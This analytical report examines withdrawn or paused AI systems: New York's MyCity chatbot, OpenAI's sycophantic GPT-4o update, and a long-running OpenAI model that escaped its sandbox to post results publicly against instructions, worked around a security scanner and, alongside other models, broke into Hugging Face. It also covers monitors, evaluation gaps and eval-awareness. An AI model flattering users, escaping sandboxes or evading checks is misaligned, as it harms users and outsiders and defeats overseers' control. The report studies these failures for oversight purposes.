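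The technology office reported much better figures in a reply that the New York City Comptroller printed with the audit: more than 95% accuracy, almost no hallucinations and negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. The auditors recalculated accuracy for August 2025 using all the questions asked and got 84.8% to 92.7%. At the summer's pace of about 1,100 questions a month, 95% accuracy would leave 55 without an accurate answer, and 84.8% would leave 167. The low hallucination count is compatible with the failures in the table because the office counted answers that were false, made up or from outside its own material, and a reply of "I don't have information on that" is not counted under that definition.

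Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Fifty were negative, which is 71% of the ratings but about 2.3% of the questions. The office's figure is based on all questions, so it counts unrated answers as satisfactory. The auditors' figure is based only on ratings, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave one.

### Would a newer model have done better?

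One possible objection to using withdrawn systems as evidence is that they only show the faults of outdated models. New York's long delay in removing the bot strengthens this objection, since anyone who dated the bot's errors by its removal would place mistakes from early 2024 in 2026. A current model would very probably know that New York businesses must accept cash, even if the search failed to find the rule.

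But a better model would not have fixed every error. The surcharge rule was only weeks or months old when Entrepreneur asked about it, so the bot needed an up-to-date page and a search that found it. The city kept working on the bot, and the technology office listed upgrades to the bot's infrastructure and content, yet the auditors still got inconsistent answers in 2025. The office did not say whether it had switched to a newer model, so the retests cannot show how much a switch would have helped.

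Evidence from newer chatbots is less direct but supports the same conclusion. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, lawyers with expertise in immigration, foreclosure and personal injury found the chatbots' advice in all three areas incomplete, inaccurate and at times dangerous. The chatbots also failed to ask for facts that a lawyer would need. Advising on a personal case is harder than looking up whether a shop must take cash, so these results are weak evidence of how often a newer MyCity bot would be wrong. They do suggest that models released after 2023 still accept users' false assumptions.

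Testing a chatbot like this is also difficult. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 2,000 distinct rules applied to the MyCity chatbot. The technology office's 48 questions would have covered less than 3% of these rules, even if each question concerned a different one. Pitis and colleagues built a small model that checks an answer against 1,000 written criteria in under two seconds, which would make much wider checking practical. Someone would still have to turn the city's rules into criteria the model can check, and revise them whenever the law changed.

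Researchers could test the objection directly by connecting a current model to the city's web pages as they stood in March 2024 and asking it the reporters' questions. Any remaining errors would come from the documents, the search, the questions, or weaknesses that newer models share with the chatbot's original model.

### Why it took 22 months

At a panel in March 2024, before the investigation appeared, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about refunds. He said government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

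After the investigation, Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the bot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online and promised to fix it. His chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that had improved with time. Public use can reveal faults that developers would not think to test for, but the city could have collected difficult questions from a small group of volunteers who knew that the answers might be wrong. Instead, business owners and their workers and tenants bore the risk. Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, said the city should take the bot down if it could not make it accurate.

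In September 2024 the city's technology commissioner, Matthew Fraser, told the council that his office collected data on the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). In December 2025 the comptroller recommended reviewing whether to continue, change or end the whole MyCity project. The technology office disagreed and said it was still improving the bot's reliability.

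The chatbot ended a few weeks later, under Mayor Mamdani. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Details "Adams Budget Crisis"* (2026) describes a $12 billion shortfall over two fiscal years, which Mamdani blamed on his predecessor. When reporters pressed him on what he would cut, he named the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost "around half a million dollars", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the bot to save money.

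Cost is a weak explanation for why the city closed the bot. Half a million dollars is about 1/24,000 of the shortfall, and Mamdani said it could not close the gap. The city had also already spent much of the money, so closing the bot could save only its upkeep. Entrepreneur, citing ABC, put the cost of building the bot's foundations at $600,000. The cost of upkeep is unclear, and the AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the social effects of AI, told the council that the city's agreement with Microsoft was outside the public record.

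The change of government seems to have prompted the closure. Adams had known of the errors for 21 months and kept the bot, while Mamdani had no stake in it and wanted examples of his predecessor's waste. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that his administration kept other AI tools and expanded a pilot of sensors that analyse street traffic, so he was not abandoning AI in general. The errors still mattered, because they explain why the transition team noticed this bot among everything else the city paid for. The bot received only about 35 questions a day, which would have been another reason to close it, but neither Mamdani nor his spokesperson mentioned how little it was used.

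By 4 February 2026 the bot's page carried a notice that its "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. Someone who read only that notice, or a database entry marked "discontinued", would probably assume that a trial had ended as planned. They would not learn that the bot had given illegal advice, that it stayed online for 22 months after this was exposed, or that the new mayor was looking for savings. An entry that read "withdrawn for giving illegal advice" would also mislead them, by suggesting that proof of the errors had been enough to make the city act.

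## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for flattery

OpenAI acted much faster than New York. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, within days and then publicly explained what had happened. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear even when this was false or bad for them.

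When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing a Bloomberg report, describes another user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI admitted that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

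Agreeing with a user is often right, so agreement alone is a poor measure of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by Meta researchers (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), counts only "inappropriate agreement", where a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. The dates below come mostly from the longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

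| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman announces that it "improved both intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and, late that night, changes its system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
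| Tuesday 29 April | First post-mortem |
| Friday 2 May | Second, longer post-mortem |

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI could edit it quickly to reduce the flattery, but replacing the model took longer because the company had to keep the service stable.

### How users' ratings tipped the balance

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals. These signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

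The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training adds up two scores:

total reward = *m* + *w* × *u*

Here *m* is the main reward, *u* is the score from user ratings, and *w* is the weight that the developers give to those ratings. An accurate answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, because it tells the user that his business plan will fail. A flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. Their totals are:

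accurate: 1.0 + 0.2*w*

flattering: 0.8 + 0.9*w*

The flattering answer wins once 0.7*w* is greater than 0.2, which happens when *w* exceeds about 0.29. At a weight of 0.2, the accurate answer scores 1.04 and the flattering one 0.98. At 0.4, the accurate answer scores 1.08 and the flattering one 1.16. The main reward still has 78% of the total weight at the tipping point, but the two answers differ by only 0.2 on that reward, compared with 0.7 on how well users like them.

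Several changes can also combine to favour the flattering answer when none would do so alone. With the ratings at a weight of 0.2, the accurate answer leads by 0.06. Suppose another change to the training gives flattering answers an extra 0.08. Without the ratings, the accurate answer would still lead by 0.12, but with both changes the flattering answer leads by 0.02. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them. This update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users and to the freshness of its data, and each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

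As with the online shop's flattering assistant, the result was misaligned behaviour caused by a specification failure, since the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

People do not consistently prefer flattery, so their preferences alone may not explain why the model learned to provide it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers. The preferred answer was usually about as agreeable as the alternative. Where the two differed, people chose the more agreeable one somewhat more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid claims on moral or personal matters, the results varied between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but in Community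 Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, they favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

ChatGPT's ratings probably resemble the votes in Chatbot Arena more closely, since both come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible even if most people usually don't favour flattery. The memory changes may have contributed too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

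### What the checks showed before release

OpenAI had run four kinds of check on the update:

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to prepared questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, and advice on subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small group of users got the new version | Users liked it and were more likely to come back daily |
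| Expert testing | Staff's impressions after long conversations with the model | Some found it "slightly off" |

None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of its release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The failure appeared in short, ordinary chats, so a fairly simple test would probably have caught it. Some other failures escape evaluations because they are rare or appear only in long tasks.

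Accounts differ on how clearly staff warned about the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was left out of the formal test results, but "slightly off" would then understate what some people at the company knew.

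OpenAI then had to choose between favourable figures and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the training, so those users' reactions were not independent confirmation. A model trained to earn such ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether it earns them through good advice or flattery. Users also rate an answer before they have acted on it. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

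Flattery can raise the result of an A/B test. Suppose that 1,000 users each compare an old answer with a new one. In 900 ordinary conversations, 52% prefer the new answer. The other 100 users have a bad plan, which the new version endorses, and 80% of them prefer it. The new version wins 548 comparisons. If it had told those 100 users the truth and only 40% of them had preferred it, it would have won 508. The company would see a more popular model, but the total would not show that the extra votes came from people with bad plans.

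OpenAI staff had noticed the fault before the public release, but the company gave more weight to the figures. The release then produced so many complaints that OpenAI could not set them aside in the same way.

### What the rollback removed

Users complained immediately. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that several journalists had contacted him about the problem by 30 April. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced.

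That version was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so the rollback removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in use. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version, made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not go back further because the March update had improved the model's maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other company leaders had also received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe.

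OpenAI promised to change its release process. It would test for sycophancy before each release and treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking it, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Some updates would go to volunteers first. OpenAI also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations, since it had not proactively announced this one. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

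### The post-mortems as evidence

Willison called the first post-mortem "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second gives a cause, a sequence of events, the results of the checks and the reasoning behind a decision that the company calls wrong. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register and the closing notice on New York's chatbot contained none of this.

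Outsiders still cannot check the explanation. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the reward signals, the size of the A/B tests or the share of answers that were sycophantic. It wrote the longer account four days after the rollback began and qualified the cause with words such as "likely". A direct test would be to retrain the update without the thumbs ratings and compare how often the two versions flatter users, but neither post describes one. The newspaper's sources also blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked, but they worked at OpenAI, so their confirmation is only partly independent.

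OpenAI's post-mortems left out two relevant facts. They mention that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", but not that the April version had made people more likely to return each day, which reporters learned from employees. They also don't mention that the restored version was sycophantic. Both omissions made the episode look more like a brief technical mistake and less like the result of a wider effort to increase use.

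### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users wanted the old model back. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 Japanese and English posts from two days that month and found that people often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an "AI boyfriend". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that one user, in a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, wrote that the model had helped with anxiety and depression. Others wanted it for practical reasons, and when Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model, about 13% mentioned relying on it for work, according to The Decoder. Samples of protest posts cannot show how common such attachment was among all users.

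Altman agreed within days to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI finally removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That is about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025. More than 22,000 people signed a petition against the decision, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that some business customers kept access until 3 April and that developers could still build the model into their own products.

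OpenAI said it retired the model because few people used it and newer models now offered the warmth its users had asked for. The company did not mention sycophancy, so the retirement looked like the replacement of an old product, although the model had been at the centre of a well-documented failure ten months earlier.

By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits over GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Raine began talking to ChatGPT about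 suicide in March, before the April update, so his case concerns GPT-4o more generally.

In February 2026 a judge coordinated this case with 11 others (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The petition for coordination covered eight cases, five of them involving wrongful death claims (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, partly through "heightened sycophancy". Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

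The coordination order settles how the courts will handle the cases, not whether the allegations are true. Outsiders could still learn more about the update from the suits, because each side can demand documents from the other before trial. Training records and internal messages would be much stronger evidence than a company's own summary of them.

### Sycophancy in later models

In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found in early tests that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

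Long conversations remained a weakness in 2026. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is confidently wrong. It started with a question that contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Whenever the chatbot corrected the mistake, the simulated user replied with a new argument, for up to 25 turns in all. A chatbot "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim as a general truth. The researchers ran 100 such questions on each model:

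| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 51% | 97% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model did not give the correct position in its first answer. Collapse rates within 25 turns were lower, at 20% to 62%, when the false assumption was a stereotype about a group of people.

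Few of the collapses happened because the model didn't know the correct position. The researchers could read some models' written reasoning, and in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, it still contained the correct position when the model gave in. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but left the correction out of its answer.

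Tang and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so their study does not show whether newer models are more or less sycophantic than the one OpenAI withdrew. The test is also somewhat artificial, since few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. The study measures whether models give in under pressure, whereas users of the April update complained mainly about unprompted praise, which a developer could reduce without making its model any less likely to give in.

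Agents may be even more prone to sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compares agents with models that answer only once and reports more sycophancy in the agents, whose repeated rounds of feedback gave them more chances to reconsider a correct answer.

### Would commercial pressure have been enough?

OpenAI withdrew the April update before any court or regulator made it, which suggests that a company worried about its reputation can withdraw a bad product quickly. Flattery also makes ChatGPT less useful for work. If it tells a programmer that faulty code is excellent, the programmer will eventually discover the faults and may switch to a competitor.

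Users in OpenAI's A/B tests preferred the update and returned more often, and neither post-mortem mentions a fall in use after the release. If OpenAI had followed its usage figures alone, it would have kept the update. It acted after its most vocal users had publicly ridiculed the answers, which they could do because the flattery was so crude. The March version drew less ridicule and remained the default.

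Commercial pressure later worked against the safer model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that GPT-5 was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend, saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but OpenAI risks repeating its April mistake if it judges a new personality by how many people come back each day.

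Commercial pressure alone would therefore probably not have led OpenAI to withdraw a model that flattered users more subtly. Users would have rated it well, and those it misled would have had little reason to complain, because they would have believed it was helping them. Lawsuits can make such a product expensive even while it is popular, but they come after the alleged harm. The Raine family sued four months after their son's death, and the eight states sued eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

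## OpenAI's long-running model and the pause in its internal use

A year after withdrawing the flattering ChatGPT update, which had reached a huge public, OpenAI paused a model that only some of its own staff could use. The model had taken unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, according to the company's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI stopped access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, changed the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access, so the case is a suspension. Outsiders had no access to the model and could hardly have noticed the suspension, so they depend on OpenAI's account of what happened.

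### What the model did

OpenAI designed the model to work on difficult, open-ended problems for very long periods without supervision. About two months before the post, the company announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a technical restriction, but the new one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, staff set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a method that improved the results significantly. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. To do so, it spent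 an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to block outside access.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, and they lowered the record from 3,030 training steps to 2,890. One of the six came from another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

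In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on. The solutions were private, but the model tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around it and wrote that it was doing so in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. If the model had lost track of the instruction about Slack, the public post would be closer to unreliability than to misalignment. Forgetting doesn't explain the other case well, because the scanner had only just blocked the model. Still, the model exceeded its authority in both cases, which makes both misaligned behaviour whatever the cause.

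OpenAI says it discovered these failures because it used the model in a limited, monitored way, but does not specify whether a person or an automated monitor noticed each one. Neither was well hidden, since one left a public page and the model announced the other. Other failures would be harder to see because many of the usual controls on AI assistants check one action at a time, and a series of acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would approve. For example, an assistant allowed to read the staff calendar and send email could send the calendar to a stranger.

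### Why use reveals what tests miss

One reason is sheer volume. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* test runs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 200 test runs miss it about 82% of the time. If people then run the model 20,000 times, they can expect about 20 cases. The same calculation for other rates shows where each method stops being useful:

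| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 200 test runs miss it | Expected cases in 20,000 runs in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 0.2 |

Evaluators would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 failure at least once. If 200 test runs show no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 300 failures in 20,000 runs.

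Use inside an AI company can reach such volumes quickly. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day that a human worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For a hypothetical staff of 1,000, that is 3,100 agent-days each day, so a failure that happens once in 1,000 agent-days would occur about three times a day. Staff still have to recognise these failures, and if they notice a quarter of the 20 cases in the table, they will know of five.

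Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action. A test task of 100 steps then goes wrong about 1% of the time, and a real task of 5,000 steps about 39% of the time. This example assumes a constant risk per step, which is probably too optimistic for a model that forgets its instructions as it goes. A short test can also end before an attempt at misbehaviour succeeds. If OpenAI had stopped the contest run after half an hour, its records would have shown the model trying and failing to get out of its sandbox.

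Real work also involves permissions and contradictions that test authors tend to leave out. An agent working for an employee may be able to reach that person's files and machines, whereas a test environment may contain nothing worth taking. In the contest, the model received two conflicting instructions about where to post, a conflict that a test author would probably have avoided.

The contest failure, however, happened during an internal evaluation of the model's research ability, not in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore did not need thousands of users to find it. A long task, conflicting instructions and a sandbox with a weakness were enough, and evaluators can arrange the first two on purpose.

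### From failures to new evaluations

OpenAI turned the failures its staff had observed into adversarial evaluations, which test whether a model can still be provoked into similar unwanted actions. The tasks were meant to resemble real use in kind and length. OpenAI reports that improving its models' results on these evaluations also made the models safer in use. This is the most valuable claim in the post, because a test is only useful if better scores go with better behaviour outside it. But OpenAI published no scores, no number of test tasks and no failure rates from before or after.

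OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the real tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards added. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. In one of these, the model looked around other machines without good reason and tried and failed to reach some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI seems to have based its rating more on the actual outcomes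 than on the harm the actions could have caused.

The replay is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI acknowledged that the model does not necessarily repeat the same action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. Also, if staff mostly picked cases that the old safeguards had missed, almost any new monitor would have caught more than they did.

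OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards for several weeks. How reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. After 3,000 runs without serious circumvention, OpenAI could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs, whereas after only 100 the rate could still be as high as about 3%. The post does not give the number of runs or the length of the pause.

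### The training pause of August 2026

A larger halt followed after OpenAI models escaped their isolation in July during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and of four other services (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Work on customer products and some other research continued. By the time of the announcement the pause was over and smaller training runs were under way, but many tasks were still waiting for more secure environments, and the largest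 planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Fortune (2026). In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

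### Who bears the risk of gradual deployment

OpenAI concluded that its experience with the long-running model supports "iterative deployment", in which a company gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and fixes the faults before widening access. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", it wrote. This approach has a clear advantage over the way OpenAI released the sycophantic update, which went to all users within two days. If OpenAI had skipped limited internal use in 2026, its customers might have been the first to encounter the same failures.

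But gradual deployment makes test subjects of the first users and anyone their model can affect. OpenAI's employees could at least know that the model was experimental and complain to the people who ran it. The contest participants had not agreed to be part of a test. They came to no obvious harm, and some gained a better training method, but a model that can post its results publicly against instructions could also post something confidential. Restricting a model to internal use limits who can give it instructions, but the model can still reach people outside the company if its sandbox fails.

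This can be much worse for outsiders, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters. On 20 July, the day it published its reassuring account of the earlier pause, OpenAI linked its own models to the break-in. That account covered internal use of the long-running model, while the break-in came from evaluations in which OpenAI was not monitoring the models' written reasoning. OpenAI later estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

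Gradual deployment also depends on people acting on what they see. An internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance, and the evaluations resumed. The company had the evidence and the power to stop the evaluations on 5 July, six days before the models first broke into Hugging Face's systems.

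A pause on one model does not necessarily slow a company down either. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, an upcoming model, after preliminary evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, OpenAI cut the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59.2% but raised the allocation to other models by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting the riskiest model may still be worthwhile, but it gives the company little extra time to study the failure before training the next model.

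The argument for gradual deployment is strongest where no safer method would have revealed the fault. In this case, OpenAI could have given the model the contest task behind a second barrier, with a simulated GitHub on the other side. The model would probably have submitted its results there, and no outsider would have seen them. Building realistic copies of every service an agent might use would be expensive, and some failures would still appear only with the real services. But a company that wants to learn from real use can reasonably be expected to contain the model at least as well as it does during tests.

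### Controlled evaluations against evidence from use

Many researchers would give a controlled evaluation more weight than anecdotes from deployment. Evaluators know how many runs they made, can repeat the same task, and can change one condition at a time to find a cause. OpenAI's July post describes a few incidents but doesn't give the number of runs that produced them.

After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Only a controlled comparison could have shown this, because in ordinary use the tasks would have differed too.

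Evaluators can also make rare failures more common. If removing the usual safeguards raises a failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, 200 test runs will produce about 20 failures, the same number expected from 20,000 runs in normal use. OpenAI similarly says that its Deployment Simulation method, in which a model continues from the opening parts of real conversations, is representative of failures above a certain frequency, while targeted tests can study behaviour that almost never happens in use. But someone has to think of the behaviour first, and before the pause OpenAI's evaluations did not cover what its long-running model went on to do.

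Results from controlled evaluations may also not carry over to real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions.

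Evaluations can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one, but those that exaggerate can still be useful for comparing two versions of a model. Suppose the old version fails in 40% of test runs and 4% of real ones, and the new version fails in 20% and 2%. The test overstates both failure rates tenfold, but correctly shows that the new version fails half as often. OpenAI could show whether its new evaluations track changes in real failure rates this way by publishing results from tests and real use side by side.

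The timing of tests also matters. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls instead for outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates support its argument about timing.

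Staff discovered the long-running model's failures while working with it. New evaluations let them test whether retraining had helped, and renewed use gave them a chance to find out whether the improvement lasted. OpenAI has since made it a general policy to combine evaluations with evidence from use. *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and explains where each falls short. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company had also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with guidelines that cover investigations of misaligned behaviour.

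Other developers could learn more from the July case if they could run the new evaluations on their own long-running models. The post describes the failures in enough detail to suggest what to test for, but it does not include the test tasks. Another company would have to write its own tasks or wait for its staff to encounter the same problems.

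## Robotaxi withdrawals under mandatory crash reporting

OpenAI could choose how much to reveal about its long-running model, but US law requires companies that run driverless taxis to report crashes and to describe safety defects in public filings. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had to stop its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and GM ended the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas and suspended parts of its service several times in 2026.

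### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports since June 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers companies that make or operate driverless vehicles, and carmakers whose driver-assistance systems steer and control speed while a person supervises. It applies to a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

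At first, companies had to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian, within one day of learning of it. They reported minor crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days and exempted minor crashes with property damage of no more than $1,000. The exemption makes trends harder to interpret. If 30 of a fleet's 100 crashes a year fall below the new threshold, its reported count drops by 30% even though its driving hasn't changed.

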